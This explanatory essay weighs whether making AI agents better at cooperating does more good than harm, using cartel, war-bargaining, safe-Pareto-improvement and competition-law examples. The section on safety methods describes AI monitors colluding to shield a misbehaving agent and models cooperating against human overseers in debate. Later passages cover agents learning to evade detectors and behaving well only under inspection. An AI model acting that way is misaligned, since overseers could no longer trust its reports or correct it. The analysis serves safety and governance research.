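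*Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) provides an even older precedent for opponent shaping. It describes an algorithm that chooses its output so that a human rival earns most by colluding with it, while the algorithm takes the larger share of the gains. In laboratory games against people, total output fell steadily and collusion increased. The researchers built on strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so knowledge about a standard model of cooperation helped them produce a cartel. But the researchers applied the idea to a market themselves, and no algorithm had learned to shape others in a cooperative setting and then done so in a market.

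Fish and colleagues leave open which part of a language model's training makes it avoid price wars, because nobody can yet reliably trace such behaviour to particular documents. Studying existing models more closely will therefore not settle the question. An experimenter could instead train two copies of a model identically, except that only one practises teamwork, and then have each set prices against copies of itself.

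## Whether greater cooperative ability does more good than harm

Training in teamwork might be worthwhile even if an experiment showed that it makes agents better at colluding, because the same ability would help them keep useful agreements. Dafoe and colleagues think that large increases in cooperative ability tend to improve welfare overall if many parties share in them, a view they call the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial".

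They offer three arguments. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect, so the benefits should often be larger. Second, if everyone gets better at coercion, nobody gains much advantage, whereas gains in cooperation add up. Third, in both evolution and human history, large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones. Dafoe later told 80,000 Hours that the hypothesis is "probably true" and compared it to the case for trade. When two countries start trading, their former partners may lose business, but almost everyone eventually finds a useful role in the larger economy.

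### What better cooperation could prevent

The clearest example of what better cooperation could achieve is avoiding war. Clifton's 2019 research agenda gives the example of two countries that claim the same territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each, country A would win a war with a probability of 70%, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. If they fight, A can expect 70 − 10 = 60 and B can expect 30 − 10 = 20. If both trust the same war simulator, they can instead run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. A can then expect 70 and B can expect 30, so each is better off by 10. Neighbouring countries probably gain too, because a war would have sent them refugees and disrupted their trade.

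The countries still need a way to make the loser accept the result. If the simulator awards the territory to A, B gets nothing, although it could expect 20 from a real war. Dividing the territory 70 to 30 would solve this, since neither country could then do better by attacking. But a division can fail if the balance of power is shifting. Suppose A's chance of winning will soon fall to 30%. B could then expect 60 from a war and would accept no less, which would leave A with at most 40. A can expect 60 if it attacks now, so it may start a war that both sides would rather avoid. If B could bind itself not to exploit its future strength, A would have no reason to attack.

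Two countries may also fail to agree because neither knows what the other would accept, so each has to weigh asking for a better deal against the risk that the other refuses. Hammond and colleagues point out that such failures come from the parties' incentives, so more capable AI may not prevent them by default. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that one possible remedy is for the parties to let their AI delegates negotiate inside a sealed system that outputs either a deal or the news that there is none. Neither party would learn how much the other had been willing to concede, so both could be frank with their delegates.

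Dafoe argues more broadly that obedient AI is not enough. Great powers could still fight a devastating war even if their AI systems did exactly what they wanted, whereas countries that cooperated well could agree to use imperfect systems only where it was safe. Hammond and colleagues also believe that few real situations are zero-sum, where one side can gain only what the other loses. If they are right, many conflicts have a solution that all sides would prefer.

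Dafoe expects developers to build some cooperative skill into AI systems even without dedicated research, because agents that cannot cooperate are less useful. He argues for the research because it would produce the skill earlier, before AI systems become very powerful.

### Whether cooperators gain more than outsiders lose

Outsiders can lose more than cooperators gain. In the earlier price cartel, the sellers gained 25 and the buyers lost 37.5. The hypothesis therefore depends on what share of the agreements that better cooperation makes possible resemble the peace settlement rather than the cartel. If each settlement adds 20 units of welfare and each cartel destroys 12.5, the new agreements do good overall only if more than 38% of them are settlements. Dafoe's judgement, which is not based on measurement, is that there are more collective gains to unlock than antisocial harms.

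The share of beneficial agreements probably differs from field to field. Within a country, courts generally enforce contracts between honest businesses but not agreements to fix prices, so cartel members have to rely on trust and retaliation. A method that let AI agents keep agreements without a court might help cartels more than honest businesses, which can already use contracts. The same method could do much more good between countries, which have no comparable court for their disputes with each other. Many useful treaties fail because nobody can enforce them.

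Some gains may also reach people who lack the skill. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three. The players had chips of different colours, and each knew only what the chips were worth to them. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade and the other two privately accepted or declined it. If both accepted, one was chosen at random to make the trade. Depending on the game, players could use a language model as an adviser, as a coach that commented on their own proposals, or as a delegate that acted for them.

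Only access to the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains. The delegates proposed trades that were better for both sides rather than exploiting players who bargained for themselves, and the gains of these unassisted players rose by 21.6%. This supports the hypothesis, but the delegates needed the other players' consent to every trade. A cartel can fix a price without its customers' consent, so the result does not show that outsiders would gain from an agreement they had no say in.

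### Whether gains in coercion cancel out

Dafoe and colleagues compare coercive skill to chess. If both players train equally hard, both improve, but neither becomes more likely to win. Similarly, if two companies become better at threatening each other, each may extract no more than before. Cooperative skill is different because an agent benefits when its partner is skilled too. An agent therefore has a reason to teach others to cooperate but none to teach them to make threats.

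The comparison assumes that both sides improve equally, and early experiments with AI negotiators show what can happen when they do not. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which tested language models negotiating prices for buyers and sellers, buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more than buyers in deals where both sides had strong agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* found a similar pattern when Claude agents spent a week trading real goods for employees at the company's San Francisco office. According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part and the deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $21.50 each. Sellers whose agent was Opus, the stronger of two models, earned $2.68 more per item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less.

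The employees with weaker agents did not clearly notice their disadvantage. This weakens the argument that gains cancel out, because people who do not know they are losing have no reason to look for a better agent. The agents in these experiments bargained without making threats, so the results are only indirect evidence about coercion. But if a modest difference in ability is worth more than a tenth of the price in friendly trades between colleagues, a similar difference could matter at least as much between enemies.

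*Agentic Inequality* (2025) uses "agentic inequality" to mean gaps in power and outcomes that arise because some people have more or better AI agents than others. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies. Everyone could have access to a basic agent, or agents could carry credentials that let people restrict their own agents to dealing with others of similar ability. The paper suggests that a solution is unlikely to come easily. It also points out that agents could reduce other inequalities, such as the imbalance of power between online platforms and their users.

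Dafoe and colleagues concede that the argument works best for threats that only transfer wealth. For threats that could lead to destruction, they rely on deterrence, pointing out that the world has not become more destructive since the invention of nuclear weapons because nuclear-armed leaders are much more careful with each other. But Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that nuclear brinkmanship had arguably imposed greater expected costs on humanity than the world wars. Both claims can be true, because a 10% chance of a war that would kill a billion people means 100 million expected deaths, roughly as many as the two world wars together caused, even if the war never happens.

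Improvements in the ability to make threats can also cancel out between two countries but still harm others. If two great powers become equally good at coercion, neither gains an advantage over the other, but both can put more pressure on their smaller neighbours.

### When people are the outsiders

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe discussed the possibility that AI systems could become much better at cooperating with each other than with humans, which would put people at a particular disadvantage. AI systems could negotiate at machine speed in their own vocabulary, and might also be able to make promises that people could not match. People could then fall behind as trading partners and decision makers. The interview also covers factory farming as a precedent. Humans have become much better at cooperating with each other, but farm animals cannot negotiate, and some of the gains have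 come from harming them.

It is unclear whether AI systems are becoming more likely to cooperate with one another at people's expense. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), language models that chose between texts about products or research papers mostly preferred those written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to those written by people. If such models made hiring or buying decisions, they might unintentionally discriminate against humans. However, these models are old, and preferring a style of writing is very different from being able to cooperate.

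People may also exclude themselves. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of research on how people and AI systems affect each other's behaviour, describes a "machine penalty", in which people often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial. The overall evidence is mixed, though. Rewards and punishments can reduce this bias, and artificial agents can sometimes make members of a group more helpful towards outsiders.

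There is also evidence that AI agents cooperate badly with each other. *CooperBench* (January 2026) found that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. This weakness may not last, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face six months later coordinated in large numbers. Dafoe gives a more fundamental reason to doubt that AI systems will cooperate well. Humans resemble each other enough to guess what others want, while AI systems could have very unusual goals. An AI system could also contain a hidden trigger that completely changes its behaviour, which would make it hard for other systems to trust it.

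People might keep up by letting AI agents negotiate for them, but they seem reluctant. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, 44% of participants preferred the adviser and only 19% preferred the delegate, which would negotiate for them. Participants often changed or ignored the adviser's and coach's suggestions, and so lost much of the benefit. If people hand over control instead, a deal between two loyal agents is in effect a deal between their owners, but if the agents pursue their own goals, the owners become third parties to a deal made in their name.

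Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic about what a powerful AI system would do to people. He uses a simple economic model to argue that, under surprisingly weak conditions, even a greedy superintelligence would not take everything. One reason is what economists call an all-encompassing interest. A ruler who gets a share of everything his subjects produce would make himself poorer by ruining them. But such a ruler can still take a great deal, and he may keep his subjects alive only for what they produce, as farmers do with livestock.

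### What the historical record can support

Dafoe and colleagues infer from evolution and human history that better cooperative abilities will probably favour large and inclusive groups. Single cells joined to form organisms, and some organisms formed colonies. Humans went from tribes to cities, then to states and a global economy. At each stage, larger groups seem to have been more effective than smaller ones that competed with them or lived off them.

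The historical record comes mostly from groups that survived, so it can make cooperation look better than it was. Suppose two tribes of 100 people each become better organised and go to war. One destroys the other and later grows to 120. Its descendants can truthfully say their tribe grew by 20%, although the total number of people fell from 200 to 120. To judge whether better organisation was good overall, a historian would also have to count the people in the destroyed tribe.

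Survival is also a poor measure of welfare. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the health and welfare of the median person probably fell after the agricultural revolution and stayed low until the Industrial Revolution. Farming also increased inequality and warfare. It spread anyway, which fits his view that competition favours groups that use a technology to gain an advantage, whether or not their members are happier.

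History supports the narrower claim that large cooperative groups can outcompete small ones. Whether this is good for people depends on whether the large groups include them. Past rulers needed farmers, workers and soldiers, so they usually had to offer them something in return. A group of AI systems that could do this work itself would have less reason to include people.

### Safety methods that rely on AI systems not cooperating

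In AI safety, the excluded party may be the people meant to control AI systems. Hammond and colleagues point out that many promising safety methods use several AI systems with conflicting objectives. In debate, for example, two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In adversarial training, developers use difficult or misleading inputs, often written by another model, to find and correct a model's misbehavior. Other methods use one model to monitor another. These methods can fail if the models cooperate against the humans.

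Suppose three monitoring models vote on whether an agent has misbehaved, and each overlooks 10% of misconduct. If their errors are independent, a majority will overlook it only 2.8% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the rate is 10%, so the two extra monitors don't help. If they vote to protect the agent, it could be close to 100%. A cartel's customers can see the price they pay, but the developers might still believe the rate was 2.8% and therefore trust the agent with tasks it was not safe enough to do.

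Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that such collusion is probably one of the biggest downsides of cooperative AI research for the safety of very advanced AI. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which introduced a test of how well language models cooperate, also acknowledges that it is unclear how to give AI systems cooperative abilities without enabling them to collude against human overseers.

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people worry too much about collusion between AI systems. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that developers can readily avoid it, even between superintelligent systems that answer questions. Collusion becomes harder as systems become more numerous and differ more in their knowledge, abilities and roles. It is also harder if they cannot communicate freely and if a single defector can expose the rest. Developers often have practical reasons to build systems this way anyway,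 since a variety of critics will find more mistakes than several copies of the same critic.

Critics reply that if many systems are much smarter than people and would all gain by cooperating, it is arrogant to assume that humans could stop them, since they might find a way to cooperate that no human had thought of. Drexler answers that this does not show that every possible arrangement would fail, and that researchers should not abandon a promising approach because of a general point about intelligence. An intermediate view is that collusion is avoidable in large and varied groups but likely in a debate between two very capable models.

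Drexler is right that collusion is not inevitable, but his argument also shows why cooperation research could be dangerous. He relies on differences between systems to keep them from colluding, while much cooperative AI research tries to help agents cooperate despite such differences. A method that lets agents with different goals and little shared experience trust each other would remove some of these obstacles to collusion. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of whether existing safety methods can withstand collusion, so it is hard to say how much this would matter in practice.

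Dafoe still supports the research because he believes global coordination is so important. But he thinks that finding out which parts of the field do more good than harm should be at the top of its agenda. That priority seems right, because people might not get a second chance after a serious failure to control powerful AI systems, whereas a mistake about pricing agents might only cost buyers money until a regulator corrects it.

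### When the hypothesis is likely to hold

Whether greater cooperative ability does more good than harm depends largely on who gains it. Equal access to a tool does not ensure equal benefits, because small groups with a lot at stake, such as the two petrol station owners, can organise more easily than their many customers. If every driver had a cheap AI agent that could join a buyers' group and negotiate, drivers might be able to organise for the first time, and a broad increase in cooperative ability could help them more than the station owners. If only the owners had such agents, they would benefit more than the drivers.

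It also matters who is outside the agreement and what they can do about it. A buyer who can switch to another seller is in a better position than one who can't, and both are in a better position than a farm animal. Even the peace settlement between countries A and B may have victims, since people in the disputed territory might not want to belong to the country that wins the simulation. If they can vote on the settlement, the two governments have a reason to consider their interests.

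Finally, outsiders need to be able to detect harmful agreements and punish them. Suppose a cartel would earn 25 units and a regulator has a 20% chance of catching it. The expected fine must exceed the gain to deter the cartel, so the fine must be above 125. If better cooperative skills also help the sellers hide their agreement, and the chance of catching them falls to 5%, the fine must be above 500. Once the fine is more than the sellers can pay, raising it further does not deter them any more. A fine may not deter AI agents that have no money of their own at all, so their supervisors would need another deterrent, such as shutting the agents down or retraining them. This works only if the supervisors can find out what the agents have done.

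## Research directions proposed as favouring cooperation over collusion

Better monitoring is one of several research directions that could help cooperation more than collusion. Dafoe and colleagues suggested some of the earliest candidates when they asked which abilities are disproportionately useful for cooperation "as opposed to coercion". That comparison omits collusion, which harms people outside the interaction, whereas coercion harms a participant, such as the target of a threat. A method can therefore protect every participant without protecting outsiders.

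### Commitments that need everyone's consent

An agent can make a unilateral commitment alone, whereas a multilateral one, such as a contract, takes effect only once several parties agree to it. Dafoe and colleagues think that multilateral commitments may favour cooperation. They do not explain why, but it is probably because nobody would agree to a threat against themselves. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Alice can make the threat credible if she can bind herself to it alone, but if every commitment needs both signatures, Bob will refuse to sign.

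Requiring consent to a commitment rules out only threats against the people who have to sign it. If Alice and Bob want to charge a high price together, both will sign, and nobody will ask their customers. They can also jointly commit to advertising against any new seller who opens a shop in the town.

Multilateral commitments are also hard to advance separately from unilateral ones. Dafoe and colleagues mention the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which American states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same. Each state binds only itself, but together the promises work like a treaty. Agents that can make unilateral conditional promises can therefore build multilateral agreements, and the same ability lets them make conditional threats.

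A court can support good agreements without supporting bad ones by choosing which contracts to enforce. In the earlier example, two towns that treat their sewage get 3 a year each, and a town that cheats gets 5 in the first year. If they sign a contract with a penalty of at least 2 for cheating, neither can gain by cheating, however little it cares about the future. The two sellers who charge 5 would need a penalty of at least 12.5. If no court will enforce their contract, the sellers still have to rely on patience, so their critical discount factor stays at 0.5 while the towns' falls to zero. Few other changes help the towns without also helping the sellers.

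This advantage disappears if agents can enforce contracts themselves. Dafoe and colleagues welcome smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) and trusted hardware because they could let agents bind themselves without a central authority, but sellers could also use them to fix prices. Research on contracts therefore most favours good cooperation if enforcement depends on somebody who can inspect an agreement and refuse to enforce it. That person has to recognise a cartel even if its members describe it as an arrangement for exchanging sales figures. Rival states, which have the most to gain from binding agreements, may not accept any such authority.

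### Safe Pareto improvements

Even parties that can sign any contract may fail to agree on one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same. Suppose the resource is worth 100 to each, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each loses 30 by fighting, whoever wins. Each can then expect only 20 from a war.

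An equal split may not appeal to the two AIs beforehand, because an AI that expects the other to yield expects to get 60. Each could instead promise to withdraw its demand if the two demands proved incompatible. But the other could exploit that promise by demanding more, so each may prefer to keep its demand.

A safe Pareto improvement keeps the AIs' demands the same but makes conflict between them less damaging. The AIs agree to bargain as they would have anyway, but to accept the result of a simulated war if their demands are incompatible. If one yields, they still get 60 and 40. If neither does, each can expect 50 instead of 20. They do not have to agree on a fair division or on which of them would have yielded.

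Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea for players who let representatives play a game for them. The players tell their representatives to consider only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently than the players do. More generally, let $\pi$ be the way all the players would have behaved and $f(\pi)$ the way they behave after the change. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if

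$$U^i(f(\pi)) \ge U^i(\pi)$$

for every player $i$ and every $\pi$ that the players might have chosen. It is "safe" because the condition holds for every $\pi$, so nobody has to predict how the original game would have gone.

Players can also do this without a simulator. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of Chicken, a game in which each of two players dares or swerves. Both get −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0, but never would because swerving is always better for the second player.

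The players each write "dare" or "swerve" and reveal their choices together, having committed beforehand to act on them in a way that turns every payoff $v$ into $0.5v + 2.5$. The disaster of −9 becomes −2, the 1 for swerving alone becomes 3, the 3 for swerving together becomes 4, and the 5 for daring alone stays the same. The new game has the same structure as the original, so the players should make the same choices. The extra value comes from the option to concede. If the first player has written "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays 3 of the resulting 8 in compensation, leaving them with 5 and 3. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, such payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable than earlier methods did.

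### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Bob gives his AI agent an additional goal, such as preventing Alice from burning money, and makes the agent care about it as much as he cares about hostile advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn 100 dollars instead of spending it on advertisements. She is as likely as before to get her way, but if the agent refuses and she carries out her threat, Bob loses nothing. Bob does not have to estimate the strength of her bargaining position, as he would if he offered her money to leave him alone. However, Alice must believe that his agent has the new goal.

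Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model with the surrogate goal gave in to the money-burning threat as often as the original model gave in to the ordinary one. Explaining the goal in the prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning the model worked best, closely followed by a three-step method. The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version in a new conversation that does not mention surrogate goals.

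The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios, the model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat, for instance when a bush fire approached a house full of cash. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning and more than 10% for the simple prompt when the model could not reason first. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, mostly because the model refused more questions. These models are now several generations old, and they could only give in or refuse, so the experiment does not show whether real threateners would switch to the harmless threat.

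### Price wars that buyers would miss

Sellers could use the same tools. Two sellers who charge 5 earn 25 together, and each may insist on 60% of that. If neither yields, a price war drives the price to zero and both earn nothing. They could instead agree to simulate the price war and let the result decide who gets the larger share of the business, while the price stays at 5. Each can then expect to earn 12.5, and the buyers miss out on the 37.5 they would have gained from a real price war.

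The sellers would still have to deter cheating, which a harmless simulation would not do. But a seller who cheats could compensate the other or burn money, both of which Sauerberg and Oesterheld include among their tools. If this cost the cheat as much as a price war would have, the cartel would be just as stable, and buyers would lose even the occasional low prices that price wars bring.

The condition for a safe Pareto improvement does not include outsiders' payoffs, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld define social welfare as the sum of the players' payoffs. The only outsiders in their model are investors who choose to bet on the outcome. A change that leaves both players strictly better off and some outsider worse off meets Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of weak collusion. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* opens with an example in which two countries both want to annex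 an oil-rich desert. The desert is "sparsely populated", but its inhabitants are not players.

Surrogate goals likewise don't help Bob's customers, who lose a seller if his agent gives in, whichever threat Alice made. Because surrogate goals preserve each side's bargaining power, they make coercion less destructive but no less successful.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) offers a way to take outsiders' interests into account. It considers how someone with a stake in the outcome should choose which of two games Alice and Bob play, without knowing how they would play either. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is certain to be better by that person's standards. A safe Pareto improvement is the special case in which the standard is that no player ends up worse off. A regulator could instead use the buyers' welfare as the standard. The simulated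 price war would not be a safe improvement by that standard, but the simulated war between the AIs would be one for their neighbours if a real war would have harmed them.

Safe Pareto improvements may also encourage tougher bargaining. An AI that would have demanded only 50% for fear of war might demand 60% once it knew that any war would be simulated. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects other parties to refuse such an improvement, and it is working out how an AI could prove that its demands do not depend on the other side's participation. If the AI raised its demands, it would be more likely to enter a real conflict with anyone who had not agreed to the improvement.

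The main doubt about funding this work is how much difference it would make. The Center thinks that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, since all of them gain. It wants to prevent them, or the people in charge of them, from ruling out the option by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, a sensible safety rule that would stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in a conflict if no human could be reached. The Center suggests an exception for such cases, though an AI might also misuse it. If the Center is right, the research would mostly help AIs keep the option open and use it early enough to prevent a war. By the same reasoning, sellers would eventually discover a profitable way to avoid price wars on their own, so the research may add little to their ability to collude.

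### Communication that favours honesty

Cheap talk is communication that is free to send and not binding. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that skill in cheap talk favours cooperation because an agent can ignore a channel that does it more harm than good. For example, Bob's agent can stop reading Alice's messages if it finds that they only ever mislead it. This protects the receiver but not third parties, since buyers cannot make two colluding sellers stop reading each other's messages.

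The sellers may even talk to each other in public. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a case in which container shipping companies announced future price increases without committing to them. The European Commission treated the announcements as signals between competitors. It imposed no fines but made the companies stop publishing such intentions. Binding announcements would have helped customers, who could have held the companies to them, but the non-binding ones mainly helped rivals decide whether to follow.

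Other aids to honest communication include mediators, reputation systems, and hardware that can prove what an agent observed. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a mediator that, unlike some earlier ones, does not punish agents that do not delegate their decisions to it. It first calculates what every agent would get if all of them acted for themselves. It then chooses actions for the agents that have delegated, to maximise their total payoff without giving any of them less than the amount calculated for it. In a two-player game, a player can never lose by delegating to this mediator.

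The two sellers would therefore both delegate. Without the mediator they would compete and earn nothing, so the mediator would set both prices at 5 and give each seller 12.5. Nobody would have threatened or deceived anyone, but a competition authority would probably still regard the mediator as the organiser of a cartel.

Whether reputation systems and verified observations help a cartel depends on who receives the information. Sellers who see each other's verified sales figures can tell when one of them is cheating on the cartel, but if only a regulator sees the figures, they help it catch the cartel. Dafoe and colleagues describe methods that would allow information to be shared with one party and withheld from another. With "structured transparency", the owner of some data can let others use it for one narrow purpose and otherwise keep it private, as when medical researchers analyse many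 people's health records without seeing any of them. A regulator could use this to test sellers' records for signs of collusion without showing either seller the other's. A platform could also score each agent on how well it has followed the platform's rules, which would help a cartel much less than a record of which sellers keep their promises to each other.

A project is much more likely to favour cooperation over collusion if it makes reports to supervisors credible without making messages between competitors more credible. Making everyone's messages more credible does little to favour one over the other.

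### Training agents to refuse harmful arrangements

Developers could also train agents not to use their abilities against outsiders, without limiting the abilities themselves. Dafoe and colleagues proposed test environments for agents' tendency to coerce. In *Collusion*, a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for similar tests of agents' ability and tendency to collude, and for ways to steer them away from collusion. In principle, such training applies equally to coercion and collusion, because a model can learn to refuse to join a cartel as well as to refrain from making threats. It would also preserve useful cooperation if the model could distinguish it from coercion and collusion.

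So far, models seem to react mostly to how somebody describes an arrangement. In the experiments with secret tools, several models refused a private channel described as unfair but accepted the same channel under a neutral description. People who want to use an agent for collusion will not describe the arrangement as unfair. Two pricing agents that keep prices high without communicating have no secret offer to refuse, so they would need to recognise the harm to buyers on their own.

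Training an agent to refuse more offers also makes it refuse useful ones. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 offers to cooperate, 20 of which would harm outsiders, and after training it refuses 90% of the harmful offers (18) and 5% of the harmless ones (49). If a harmful arrangement does ten times as much damage as a harmless one does good, the training prevents 180 units of harm and loses 49 units of benefit, so it is worthwhile. If a harmful arrangement does only twice as much damage, the training prevents 36 units of harm for the same loss, so it does more harm than good.

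Careful design may reduce this drawback. In Oesterheld and colleagues' experiment, the method with a separate step for detecting surrogate threats had fewer side effects than prompting or fine-tuning the whole model. Developers could try the same design for collusion, using one model call only to identify who would lose by an arrangement and another to do the task if nobody would. Identifying these people would be harder than detecting a threat to burn money, because the agent's instructions may not mention them.

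The agent's owner may also not want the training. Fish and colleagues' pricing agents kept their prices high while following an instruction to maximise long-term profit. An agent that did not keep prices high would earn its owner less, and the owner could switch to another model or fine-tune an open one. A developer can reduce collusion through training only if owners cannot easily find an agent that will collude, or if the law makes them liable for what their agents do.

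### Remedies from competition law

Idowu and colleagues ask which of the methods that societies have long used to fight human cartels would work for AI agents. This research addresses collusion directly, and it favours good cooperation to the extent that the remedies affect only harmful agreements.

Sanctions can favour cooperation over collusion if somebody can tell which agreements are harmful. In 2016, the European Commission fined truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros for coordinating their prices for years. A platform could similarly reduce a learning agent's reward, remove its access to a message channel, or exclude it. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which Q-learning agents set prices for competing platforms. The agents reliably learned to collude until the experimenters added a penalty for prices above the market average. As the penalty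 grew, collusion fell almost to zero. A suitable benchmark may be hard to find outside a simulation, because a cartel that includes the whole market also raises the average.

Penalties on agents are easy to escape, because a developer can change an excluded model slightly and enter it again under a new name. An excluded company cannot change its identity as easily. Punishing the owner is therefore better, although the owner may not have known what the agent would learn. Overly broad penalties also discourage legitimate cooperation, for the same reason that overly broad refusals do.

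Leniency programmes set cartel members against each other by rewarding the first to confess. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing the cartel it belonged to. Idowu and colleagues describe a version that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing agents. If one agent cuts its price and the others try to punish it by cutting theirs, the platform guarantees the first agent's revenue.

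The formula for the critical discount factor shows why this could work. With a guarantee of $g$ per round, a seller who cheats gets $g$ instead of the punishment payoff $n$, so the condition for a stable cartel becomes

$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{d-c}{d-g}.$$

For the two sellers, $d$ is 25 and $c$ is 12.5. Without a guarantee, the threshold is 0.5. A guarantee of 10 raises it to 0.83, and a guarantee of 12.5 raises it to 1, so no cartel can last between sellers who value the future even slightly less than the present. If both sellers understand this, they never form a cartel and the platform never pays. The rule does not affect the two towns, because nobody offers a guarantee to a town that stops treating its sewage.

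But agents might abuse such a scheme by taking turns at colluding and confessing to collect the rewards, or by filing false reports against competitors. An agent that learned to collude through trial and error may also not represent what it does as collusion, and so have nothing to confess. Banerjee's rule avoids this last problem because it rewards a price cut, which the platform can observe without a confession.

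Market design can make collusion harder. In an open auction with rising bids, bidders can signal to each other and immediately punish anyone who breaks an agreement. Sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others and win a contract before they notice. New competitors can also disrupt collusion. The three French mobile operators jointly avoided cheap tariffs until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012, after which they launched their own budget brands. For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest hiding bids from other agents, delaying information about competitors, changing agents' identities, and mixing agents built on different models. They cite a 2025 experiment by Keppo and colleagues in which larger and more varied groups of language-model agents colluded less.

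If a platform applied these measures everywhere, they would disrupt good agreements too. A delay in detecting cheating, for instance, destabilises the towns' agreement as much as the sellers'. The measures favour cooperation only because people can choose where to use them, for example in a marketplace but not in a water authority. That choice is less effective when the same agents both compete and share legitimate tasks. Some of the measures also conflict, since an agent that cannot send messages cannot report a cartel.

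Brero and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, trained a simulated online marketplace to decide which sellers' offers to show prominently to buyers. The learned rules prevented collusion between pricing programs, even when sellers behaved differently or had different costs than in training. But a real marketplace's operator may not want such rules, because collusion can raise its income. For example, if two sellers sold five units in total at a price of 5, an operator taking 10% of their revenue would get 2.5, but it would get nothing if competition drove the price to zero.

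### Whether anti-collusion research teaches collusion

Anyone who wants to collude can use a list of conditions that prevent collusion to learn what to avoid. For example, if sellers read that collusion is less likely when they use a mixture of models, those who want to collude can all buy the same one.

The danger is probably small for general findings like these. Economists published most of them long ago, and competition authorities and anyone else can already read in Ivaldi and colleagues' 2003 report how delays and rare, large orders affect cartels. The people who set the rules can also use these findings more easily than the people who have to follow the rules. For example, knowing that sealed bids prevent collusion does not help a bidder much if the auctioneer chooses the format.

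Detectors are more dangerous to share, because sellers with a copy of the regulator's detector can train their agents to evade it. The fine needed to deter a cartel then rises, as it did when sellers became better at hiding their agreement. Even if sellers have no copy, their agents might learn to evade the detector if they repeatedly lose rewards for behaviour that it flags. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits alongside triggered ones, so that agents cannot learn to behave well only when they expect an inspection.

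Test environments can also be used for training. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants someone to build a large, complex benchmark for collusion. A developer could use a benchmark that scores how well agents collude to train them to collude better. Testing whether agents choose to collude is less risky, though someone could train agents to score highly on that too.

On balance, anti-collusion research still looks better than the alternatives for this purpose. Sellers already have a profit motive to learn to collude, and pricing programs have learned to do so from profit feedback alone. But regulators and platforms cannot detect or prevent collusion unless someone does the research. The side effects come mostly from particular products, such as a public detector, and researchers can often withhold these while publishing the rest.

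### Agreements that include the people they affect

Collusion needs an excluded party, so researchers could also look for ways to include that party in the agreement. This would address the problem in Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of a two-part service, where humanity cares about the quality of the service but "we are not a player in the game". People get the worst possible outcome even though the agents' payoffs are within 4 points of what people want.

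Suppose a mediator had to count the buyers as a party and could not make them worse off than under competition. The two sellers would gain 25 by charging 5, but the buyers would lose 37.5, so the sellers could not fully compensate them even with their whole gain. The mediator would reject the cartel but still approve the towns' agreement, which harms nobody. Requiring consent from everyone affected distinguishes the two agreements by their effect on outsiders, which most of the abilities behind cooperation do not do.

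The outcome depends on the starting point, however. If the sellers already charged 5 and the mediator could not make anyone worse off than at that price, the buyers would have to pay them at least 25 to bring the price back to zero. The buyers would accept, because the lower price is worth 37.5 to them, but the sellers would keep their cartel profits permanently. Others would then have a reason to form a cartel quickly and wait for buyers to pay them to stop. The rule therefore has to protect people from losses relative to fair competition, which somebody has to define.

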